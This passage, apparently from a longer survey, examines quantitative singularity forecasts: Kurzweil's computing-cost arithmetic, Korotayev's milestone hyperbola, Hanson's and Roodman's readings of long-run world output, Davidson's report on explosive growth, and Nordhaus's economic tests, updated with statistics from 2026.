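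Kurzweil chose the right-hand column. He argued that the early 2030s would not count as the singularity because machines would not yet have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds this hard to follow, as would most readers. If the world were adding the equivalent of every human mind each year, it would be odd for nothing disruptive to happen for another decade or more. The billion might mark the latest point by which something must have changed, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the change at that point.

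The table also implies very fast progress. Getting from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about 30 doublings, or one every five or six months between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At the yearly doubling Kurzweil usually quoted, they would take 30 years and end in the early 2060s. The curve in his appendix speeds up more gently and reaches 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2049.

A larger problem is that Kurzweil's equations don't change in 2029, when he expected machines to match people. He thought machines would then redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but his curve continues as if human engineers were still doing the work. Solomonoff's equations treat the handover from people to machines as the most important event. At Kurzweil's prices, ten thousand brains' worth of hardware would cost only $10 million by the late 2020s, so machine researchers could match the human community almost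 at once. From that point, Solomonoff's example takes less than six years to reach infinity. Human-level AI in 2029 would then imply a singularity in the mid-2030s, not 2045. But if ideas get harder to find fast enough, there might be no runaway at all, and the date would depend on much more than computing power.

### What a wrong brain estimate costs

At a symposium in 2000, the critic Edward Rothstein told Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he assumed. Kurzweil replied that this would hardly matter, because an error of a factor of a thousand would add nine years to his forecast, a factor of a million seventeen years, and a factor of a billion twenty-six (*Information Technology Symposium*, 2000).

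The arithmetic is right, given his doubling times. If the brain does F times as much computing as estimated, hardware has to double log₂F more times, so the delay is log₂F times the doubling time. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay if power doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years | Kurzweil's answer in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
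| 1,000 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 9 years |
| 1 million | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | 17 years |
| 1 billion | 30 years | 60 years | 120 years | 26 years |

Kurzweil's answers are slightly shorter than those in the yearly column because he expected doublings to keep getting faster. With Solomonoff's four-year halving of costs, the same factor of 1,000 would postpone human-level hardware by 40 years. Kurzweil's two estimates for the brain, 10^16 and 10^19, differ by that factor. He also noted that some estimates were lower than his by a factor of 100, which would bring the date forward by six or seven years with yearly doublings.

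So the forecast can be roughly right even with a bad estimate of the brain's computing power, but only if the assumed hardware trend is right. An error in the doubling time shifts the predicted date more, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion.

Kurzweil has kept both dates, 2029 and 2045. His publisher, Penguin, says his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* forecasts AI above human level by the end of the decade and, by 2045, direct connections between brains and AI that enhance human intelligence a millionfold. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu, September 2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that he still holds to both dates.

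In 2005 Kurzweil's figure for 2045 was a billion, a thousand times the newer one. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the older calculation compared new machines with all human brains and the newer one describes what people gain by merging with AI. However, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him using the billion for the merger as well. A goal a thousand times smaller should arrive about ten doublings sooner, unless hardware has fallen behind. The date did not move, which suggests that the calculation never constrained it very much. The same source notes that Kurzweil scored his past predictions at 86 percent accurate in 2010, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

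### Whether more computing power makes a mind

An obvious objection to these forecasts is that making a computer faster does not make it cleverer, and none of the four forecasters denied this. Solomonoff called the general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck, and Kurzweil wrote that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". Kurzweil's answer was that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but AI Impacts points out that he never worked out how many years this knowledge would take to yield the software.

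In 2005 the objection looked strong. A commenter on Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post about Kurzweil's book, estimated that the fastest computers had become roughly 540 times more powerful in 25 years with no sign of a breakthrough in AI. He added that no existing technique would suddenly produce human-like AI even on a machine another 5,000 times faster.

That now looks wrong, or at least much too confident. Neural networks already existed in 2005. With far more computing power and data, and some new designs, by 2026 they were supplying core insights for solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. The hardware forecasters were right that machines would become much more capable as computing got cheaper, and their critics mostly expected software to delay this for longer than it did.

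The evidence gives less support to the particular dates. Kurzweil expected brain scans and models of brain regions to lead to human-level AI by 2029, but progress so far has mostly not depended on them. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, he will have been right about the year and largely wrong about the method, which resembles von Foerster's good forecasts of population in the 1980s. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 also differ in difficulty. Passing for a person in conversation is a modest goal by the standards of 2026. He has also said that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...", which is still a demanding forecast with about three years to go.

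### Whether the trend can last

Another objection is that exponential trends level off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil saw exponential curves everywhere, from transistor density to the number of mobile phones, and plotted them all on logarithmic scales. The economist John Quiggin, reviewing Kurzweil's book in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (Quiggin, 2005), noted that transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years if existing trends continued. A commenter on the review added that clock speeds had already stopped rising because chips would melt above about 4 gigahertz.

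Kurzweil had a better answer to this than his critics sometimes allowed. He agreed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would end, and in 2001 he predicted that it would do so by 2019. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology on the curve, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and engineers had found a new technology each time the previous one reached its limits.

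When processor frequency reached its limit, for example, manufacturers put more processors on each chip, which does not help every program but suits neural networks very well. The curve also left out progress from better algorithms. Between 2019 and 2026, they reduced the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, halving it about every nine months.

Four successful changes of technology make a fifth plausible, but they do not show that it will come on time or keep the same pace. The 2045 calculation also requires a pace about twice as fast as the one Kurzweil measured in 2001. His record is better evidence that computing will keep getting cheaper than it is for any particular year.

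### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil had another kind of evidence, in charts that list the great events of evolution and history and show how long each one took to follow the last. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took one of these charts, based on a list by Theodore Modis, and turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length. The rates fit this equation almost perfectly:

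events per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola, with a finite-time singularity in 2029. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential without noticing that his own chart implied a date. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027. Both are close to von Foerster's date, and the equation is nearly the same as his.

The problem is that someone has to choose the events. Suppose a historian in the year 2000 knows the recent past in more detail than the distant past, and so lists events that are each about half as long ago as the one before: 4,000 years, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and so on. The gap after each event is then half its distance from the present, and the rate is exactly 2/(2000 − t). This is Korotayev's equation with the historian's own date in place of 2029. The list covers billions of years, so for most of it the difference between 2000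 and 2029 is negligible. Selective memory would therefore produce a near-perfect fit even if nothing in the world had accelerated.

Korotayev stresses that Panov worked independently of Kurzweil, which reduces the worry that one author chose the list's entries to suit a theory. It does little to reduce hindsight bias, because both authors were looking back from about the same time. The resemblance to world population growth is more impressive, since nobody chose the population figures to fit a story, but population stopped following its curve decades ago.

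One can roughly check the equation against recent history. It implies one event on the scale of the Industrial Revolution per century around 1829, one every five years in 2019, and about one a year in December 2026. About three should therefore have happened since 2019. AI may well be one, but it is hard to name the other two. Korotayev himself reads the date as a turning point after which development gradually slows, and does not expect an explosion. His reading fits the history of population better than it fits Kurzweil's forecast.

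### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

Quiggin took the hardware trend more seriously than most reviewers in 2005 and asked how it would affect economic growth. Computers might keep doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, and so contribute less and less to growth. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computers. This had already happened in communications, where, by his figures, the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990.

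Which one happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price halves every year. If the elasticity is 1.2, total spending on computing rises by about 15 percent a year and grows tenfold in 17 years, so computing takes up an ever larger share of the economy and raises overall growth. If the elasticity is 0.8, spending falls by about 13 percent a year and shrinks to a tenth in the same period, so computing becomes nearly free and has little effect on growth. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps the economy on its familiar path, and Quiggin called this a knife-edge. He thought the true figure was a little above 1.

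A reader of the original post objected that elasticity is a symptom, not a cause. If machines can take over almost everything, people will keep finding uses for more computing, and the elasticity will be high. This seems right, so past elasticities are a poor guide to a future in which machines can do new kinds of work. They do explain why so much progress in hardware has had so little effect on growth. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that US growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024 and exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

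Quiggin published his review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI, like fusion power, 20 years away. That estimate is hard to reconcile with what AI systems were already doing in mathematics, but his economic argument does not depend on it, and he restated the argument without it in November. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he asks whether demand for AI will grow fast enough, as its price collapses, to pay for the data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, he writes, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged, and investors will lose most of their money. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible but says that nobody can be sure.

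On that view, a machine could meet Vinge's definition before 2030 while output kept growing at its usual rate, at least for some years, because building houses and looking after patients takes more than brilliant new mathematics. Dating an economic singularity therefore requires looking at production as well as computers, and the economist William Nordhaus devised tests for doing so.

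## Two readings of economic history: Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's 2047

Nordhaus tested recent statistics for signs of a speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson and David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked instead at thousands of years of estimated gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Hanson saw a few long eras of steady growth separated by jumps in the growth rate, while Roodman saw a single curve that has been getting steeper all along. Both concluded that output might grow far faster within this century, but only Roodman's equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

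### A savings rate on its way to 100 percent

Hanson's earliest forecast covered a much shorter period. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, treated growth as a matter of supply and demand for investment. Technology determines how many worthwhile projects exist, and people's patience determines how much they will invest in them. He assumed that people discount the future by about 3 percent a year and want a higher return the faster they expect to get richer. If consumption per person grows at rate g, investors need a return of g + 3%. If population grows at rate n, the whole economy grows at g + n. Dividing total growth by the required return gives a savings fraction:

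savings fraction = (g + n)/(g + 3%)

The fraction compares savings with the part of each project's benefits that investors keep, which Hanson guessed was half. It rose from 34 percent in 1825 to 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995, or about two points a decade. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100 percent around 2150, which the formula gives only when g is infinite. With population growth at its 1995 rate of 1.4 percent, a fraction of 80 percent corresponds to 5 percent growth in consumption per person, 90 percent to 13 percent, and 95 percent to 29 percent. Explosive growth would therefore begin around 2130.

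Hanson did not say what would take over from human minds. He expected the cumulative effect of all new technologies to raise the return on capital, in which he included skills. A single invention could raise it sooner only if it improved even the worst investment people still considered worth making, and he found it hard to see how one could. He noted that even free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers delivery.

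The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the trend rested on three data points, not counting one for 1750 that Hanson had called very crude. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was "especially problematic" and said he was already working on another model. He had announced that model the month before in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an online message dated 5 June, where he wrote that the economy might switch to a much faster kind of growth within about 50 years. Hanson therefore had two forecasts in circulation, a century apart, in the month his essay appeared.

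### Hanson's three eras

The new model, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, covers two million years with 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economic historian Bradford DeLong. (The figures below come from Hanson's revision of May 2000.) Hanson first added together several quantities that each grow at a constant rate. A fast-growing quantity can start out too small to notice and still overtake the others, just as farming communities grew for several thousand years before they made up most of the world economy. He then tried a more flexible way of combining an old economy, x, with a new one, y:

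output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch from the old growth mode to the new one more abrupt. Hanson's best fit had an abrupt switch from foraging to farming (a = 2.4) and a very gradual one from farming to industry (a = 0.094).

| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, flexible fit | Doublings of output, flexible fit |
|---|---|---|---|
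| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 9.2 so far |

The simple sum needed a fourth quantity, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson could not match to any historical era. He preferred the flexible fit, partly because it needed only three.

Hanson forecast the next jump by assuming it would resemble the earlier ones. In the flexible fit, each era's doubling time was between about 150 and 240 times shorter than the one before, counting the growth of animal brains before humans as an era. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he describes a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

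The date comes from assuming that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry had already gone through more doublings than foraging or farming, so by that comparison the jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasts for about 16 doublings, as the growth of brain size did, the jump would come in 2072. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and the simple sum gives dates from 1963 to 2162. These dates span two centuries even though they come from one author and one set of data, so the method can hardly date the jump.

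Hanson was more confident about the speed of the next era than about its timing, because his flexible fit to data up to 1900 alone gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition from farming to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. However, the world has never grown as fast as that doubling time implies. His formula puts growth at about 5 percent a year in 2000 and 5.5 percent in 2020. World output actually took 19 years to double after 2000, growing about 3.7 percent a year.

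### Copies of people

Hanson's 1998 curve did not assume any particular machine, although he mentioned forecasts that computers would replace most human labour. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he explained what might cause the jump. An invention that improves only one sector cannot cause it, because no sector is large enough. Human time and attention are scarce everywhere, and wages alone make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Something that replaced human workers would therefore affect nearly all production at once.

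He thought the best chance of this within a century was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Growth would speed up even if the emulations were no cleverer than people, because factories can make computers much faster than parents can raise children, computing keeps getting cheaper, and a bigger computer industry would improve its products sooner. Solomonoff had also relied on cheap copies, but only of researchers, whereas Hanson's emulations could do any job.

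The article gives simpler figures than the paper. Doubling times fell from about 250,000 years to 900 and then to 15, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold. Hanson expected another jump of that size to make the economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. Hanson's shorter times seem to rely on the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier fit.

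AI systems have since become capable without anyone emulating a human brain. This does little to weaken the economic argument, which only requires machines that can do most important mental work and are cheap to copy. But it does mean that the historical pattern Hanson describes is separate from brain emulation, the mechanism he proposes. The pattern suggests a jump in growth without identifying a cause, and emulation would progress on its own schedule.

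### Roodman's single curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted one equation to the whole period since 10,000 BC. His estimate for that year is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each. By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion in the same 1990 dollars. A technical companion, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), gives the mathematics, which in simplified form is

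growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, and s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productively. The term δ is slightly negative, because machines wear out and people forget knowledge. B plays the same role as ε in the hyperbolic equation. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

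Roodman's main addition to the work of von Foerster and Kremer was to include shocks. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as errors. In Roodman's model, a plague or a lucky invention changes output, which changes all later growth. He ran thousands of simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC. A few took off thousands of years early, and others had still not taken off by AD 5000. The median history exploded in 1527.

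When Roodman's model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable, but in the model the chance of no explosion was about 1 in 10^69. He calculated both that probability and the 95 percent range assuming that the equation is right.

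He had a theoretical reason for using it. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice as many workers, machines and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. With four times the output to reinvest, the next generation can add 4 units to each input instead of 1, taking each from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36.

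Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and labour grow at a fixed rate regardless of the economy's size. The economist Robert Solow made this assumption in the 1950s, and his model produces steady growth because it assumes steady growth in these inputs. Roodman found that once every input depends on output, as it surely does over thousands of years, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either decays or explodes.

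### The missing acceleration

Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted each observation from the data before it. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations that started from 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, so the Industrial Revolution was bigger than a random fluctuation around his curve. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

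In the hyperbolic formula, without shocks or depreciation, the number of years until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. For that to happen in 2047, output should already have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It was growing at only about 3.5 percent, which would put the date at 2071.

The likely reason is that Roodman's equation has only one variable. It treats a dollar of output in 2019 like one in 1500, as if the demographic transition had never happened. Roodman thought AI was the most plausible way for the acceleration to resume, but the equation does not include AI. The 2047 date is effectively based on the assumption that something had already replaced population growth by 2019.

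The median date also depends on which data he used:

| Data | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC (his preferred choice) | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient figures lowered | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient figures raised | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BC | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BC, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
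| The same period, with DeLong's estimates | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

The most worrying comparison is between the first row and the row that ends in 2000. Adding 19 years of data postponed the predicted explosion by 16 years. A forecaster using this method would have predicted a singularity 31 years away in 2000 and 28 years away in 2019.

Roodman didn't take the infinity literally. He suggested that time lags, limited resources or people's own reactions would prevent it. In one simulation where production used up natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could go sharply up or down, a more defensible claim than the 2047 date.

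### What the ancient figures can support

Hanson found that his exponentials fitted the data much better than a hyperbola did, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 10 percent. His best hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. But the exponentials were bound to fit more closely, because they had eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has at most three. Roodman's model follows the long-term trend with four constants and fits worst around the Industrial Revolution, which Hanson's model treats as the start of a new era.

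More data might settle the matter, but nobody measured world output before modern times. Roodman took his early population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their estimates, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published series seldom differ from theirs by more than 30 percent, but the compilers copied and adjusted each other's numbers, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

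Income estimates are no more reliable. The historian Angus Maddison estimated that world income per person fell from $467 to $453 between AD 1 and 1000, while DeLong's method gives a rise from $404 to $494. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. His figures therefore show income falling after the Black Death, although historians think that surviving Europeans became better off.

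The data for the foraging era are worse still. Hanson used only two figures from before 10,000 BC, and one of them was an estimate of half a million people about 750,000 years ago. Roodman found that the land area and population density stated for that estimate give 9.65 million. When he wrote to Kenneth Weiss, the anthropologist responsible, Weiss readily assumed there was a mistake. The corrected figure is more than twice the 4 million usually given for 10,000 BC, so it would mean that the population shrank over most of the era Hanson describes as steady growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson acknowledged that data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

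Roodman tested for bad data by raising or lowering all the ancient figures together, and his projected date moved by only three or four years. This test leaves out errors in individual figures, which matter most to the dispute. If the estimate for AD 1 alone is too low, growth was faster before that year and slower afterwards than it seems, and some of the acceleration disappears. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows how much the projected date varies when it is based on short stretches of the record. Growth between about AD 1 and 500 implies that output would become infinite somewhere between 1700 and 2000, while growth between 500 and 1000 implies a date around 2100.

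### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough critique of the hyperbolic reading. Garfinkel examined the standard population series and several archaeological datasets, and traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, so it might have been a one-off change.

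Garfinkel also doubted that one equation could describe such different societies. Foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate much capital. Farmers before 1800 relied on muscle, wind and wood for energy, few of them could read, and almost nobody did organised research. He thought Kremer's model probably exaggerated how much early growth came from innovation rather than from clearing land or spreading existing crops.

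Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel's hypothesis was that the growth rate rises in proportion to output, which means the exponent B is 1. Any B above 0 leads to a singularity, only at a different speed. Roodman is right about this, but Garfinkel's estimate of B from population figures up to 1700 was between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, so twelve thousand years of data aren't enough to determine whether growth leads to a singularity.

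The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended gradual acceleration by comparing population growth before and after AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. Nobody thinks it grew nearly that much, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano admitted that the argument depends on the estimate for AD 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would have produced a 100-fold increase over the earlier period. The usual estimates imply a 33-fold to 75-fold increase, close enough to 100-fold that an error in the AD 1 figure could explain the apparent acceleration.

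Christiano still preferred the continuous curve. He argued that three separate exponentials need more constants and fit very badly after 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Global figures for that period are also shaky, and the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost.

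Garfinkel seems to be right that the evidence from before 1500 is too weak to establish hyperbolic growth. That leaves one well-documented acceleration, from about 1500 to the early twentieth century, and we cannot tell from one case whether or when another will follow.

Roodman pointed out that Hanson's eras also lead to a singularity if the pattern continues, so rejecting the hyperbola does not imply steady growth. Suppose the next era doubles output every two weeks and lasts for ten doublings, or 20 weeks. An era a hundred times faster would follow and last less than a day and a half. The lengths of all later eras add up to a finite time, so output would become infinite within five months of the first jump. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the process within a few decades.

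In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that replacing the continuous curve with separate eras would weaken his case for explosive growth this century but not defeat it, because either pattern shows that growth rates can change enormously. Christiano summed up the historical evidence on whether growth will accelerate soon as "maybe, maybe not", which is a fair reading but gives no date.

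### Davidson and the steady century

The best evidence against another acceleration is the past 150 years of steady 2 percent growth in the United States. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) concluded that this record does not rule out growth above 30 percent a year by 2100. His main reason was that the theory that explains the earlier acceleration also explains why it stopped.

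That theory describes a loop between people, ideas and output, which Davidson thinks the demographic transition broke in about 1880. With the loop broken, the theory no longer predicts acceleration, so a century without any should not surprise its supporters. Like Scott Alexander, Davidson argued that AI could restart the loop if it could do people's work in both production and research.

Davidson also had trouble finding a convincing theory in which steady growth would last. In most models, growth stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value, and the slightest change to it makes growth explode or die away. He gave a probability of about 75 percent to the explanation Jones favours, in which steady growth depends on an ever larger number of researchers and will slow as population growth does. If that is right, the century of steady growth was a temporary balance. Davidson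 expected growth to decline without advanced AI.

This argument makes the recent record weak evidence against explosive growth, but it is no evidence that explosive growth is coming. It also relies on the increasing-returns theory of earlier growth, which Garfinkel had questioned. Davidson accepted that ancient data could not settle the question and instead gave weight to Kremer's comparison of isolated regions. He added that people who distrust all the theories should not be confident either way, because growth has risen greatly before for reasons they do not claim to understand.

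He gave at least a 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by 2100, and at least a one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying the two gives at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth, and his own estimate was about 30 percent. Economists in a survey he cites were far more sceptical. Each was 90 percent sure that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100, though the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI.

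In Roodman's model, growth first passes 30 percent in 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson built a version that starts from the growth of recent decades, about 3.5 percent, and keeps the historical tendency to accelerate. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years, into the 2080s. He trusted this version more than Roodman's, but he based his overall probability mainly on whether AI could replace human labour, which no one can determine from output figures.

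He also expected 30 percent growth to appear in some large part of the economy before it appeared in the whole. In 2021 he saw no sector that could dominate the economy growing at close to that rate, which made him somewhat sceptical of explosive growth before about 2040.

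## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

In 2015, six years before Davidson looked for a fast-growing sector, the Yale economist William Nordhaus first circulated a longer list of warning signs. In the revised draft, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he dates the singularity to when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, and asks which official statistics would start to change before then.

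Nordhaus began with the same trend as Kurzweil: by his figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, after inflation. But he argued that this has "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth", because people also need food and houses, and making those takes labour, energy and materials. Cheap computing speeds up the whole economy only if information can replace these other goods and inputs.

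### Two routes to faster growth

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio in which people use two things changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. As with Quiggin's elasticity of demand, the dividing line is 1. When information gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

Nordhaus's demand route runs through consumers. Suppose productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information goods and not at all in everything else. The ratio of spending on information to spending on other things then grows at this rate:

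(σ − 1) × (difference in productivity growth)

If σ is 1.25, the share grows by 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 percent a year. Computers made up about 2 percent of US consumption in 2000, so their share should have reached 2.6 percent a decade later. Nordhaus says this is almost exactly what happened. If σ were 0.75, the share would have shrunk to about 1.6 percent.

Even in the favourable case, at 2.5 percent a year, information would need more than 150 years to go from 2 percent of spending to half. Total consumption can also never grow faster than the information sector, which grows at 10 percent a year in this example. Shifting demand toward information can therefore raise growth a great deal, but not without limit.

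The supply route runs through production. Here, information capital, meaning computers, software and the like, replaces workers. Take an economy that makes one unit of output from one unit of labour and one of effective information capital (the number of machines multiplied by how good they are), with half of all income going to each. Now hold labour fixed and add machines:

| Effective information capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
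|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Capital's share of income at 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 99% |

In the σ = 0.5 column, output can at most double, however good the machines get, because labour limits it. In the σ = 2 column, labour soon hardly matters, and output rises almost in proportion to the machines.

Unlike labour, machines are themselves a product of the economy, so more output pays for more machines. Once labour has stopped mattering, Nordhaus's growth rate is

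growth = h + s(Y/K)e^(ht)

where h is the rate at which machines improve, s is the fraction of output that people invest, Y/K is output per unit of capital at the start, and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate itself rises exponentially. This is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred, and it never reaches infinity at a finite date, so Nordhaus had to choose a threshold.

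Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, σ at 1.25 and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are growing by 200 percent a year, even though workers' share of total income shrinks toward zero.

Nordhaus argued that earlier machines multiplied human work, whereas the machines behind a singularity would replace human intelligence. This was his answer to economists who might object that machines have been replacing people for two centuries without causing a singularity. He gave the example of aircraft. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

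### What the tests found

To test the demand route, Nordhaus used official figures on 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. He checked whether the goods whose prices fell fastest took a growing share of spending. Overall, their share shrank slightly, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telecommunications, internet services and other information goods did gain share as they got cheaper, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them.

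He applied six tests to the supply route:

| What should happen before a singularity | US data | Result | When growth would pass 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Non-farm business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: estimates from 0.5 to 1.3 | – |
| 2. Productivity growth rises | By decade, 1890–2014 | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| 3. Capital's share of income rises | 1948–2015 | Positive: up 0.47 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
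| 4. Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | – |
| 5. Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive but slow | More than 100 years away |
| 6. Productivity speeds up outside the information industries | By industry, 1987–2014 | Negative: no general speed-up | – |

The first test matters most, since the supply route cannot start unless σ exceeds 1, but it is also the least informative. Nordhaus estimated σ at 1.08 for the whole period when he assumed that new technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, and at 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. For information-processing equipment alone, the estimate is higher, at 1.57 between 1929 and 2015. But for 2000 to 2015 it drops to 0.71, and for computers to 0.60. Computers became a smaller part of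 the capital stock even though they kept getting cheaper.

The second test uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from more labour or capital. It averaged 1.0 percent a year between 2000 and 2014, far below its rate in the 1950s.

The date of 2100 comes from the third test. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He extended that share's trend since 2000 until it reached 80 percent. His summary table gives "100 years", which would be a little later than 2100. He called the exercise primitive. He counted all income except workers' pay as capital income, and some economists attribute much of the rise in that total to housing or measurement errors.

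In the sixth test, Nordhaus responds to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who had argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology. If statisticians undervalued the software an airline used, the gain would still appear in the airline's productivity, because it would seem to produce more from the same inputs. Among the industries whose output is easiest to measure, he found only one with exceptional productivity growth, computers and electronics, at 8 percent a year. Productivity growth in fishing had sped up about as much as in some industries that relied heavily on computers.

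Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". Four of his supply tests were negative or ambiguous, and the two positive ones pointed to a date about a century away. In the version published in the *American Economic Journal*, Nordhaus (2021) called this conclusion tentative and offered the tests as a source of "early warning signs". The tests are worth repeating because the data files he deposited with the article date almost entirely from 2014 to 2019, before generative AI came into wide use.

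### The same statistics in 2025 and 2026

Labour's share of income in US non-farm business fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That leaves 47.3 percent for everything else. Nordhaus's projection implies a capital share of about 40 percent in 2015 and 45 percent in 2026, so the current figure is roughly two points above his projection. Continuing from 47.3 percent at his rate moves the projected date from 2100 to 2096.

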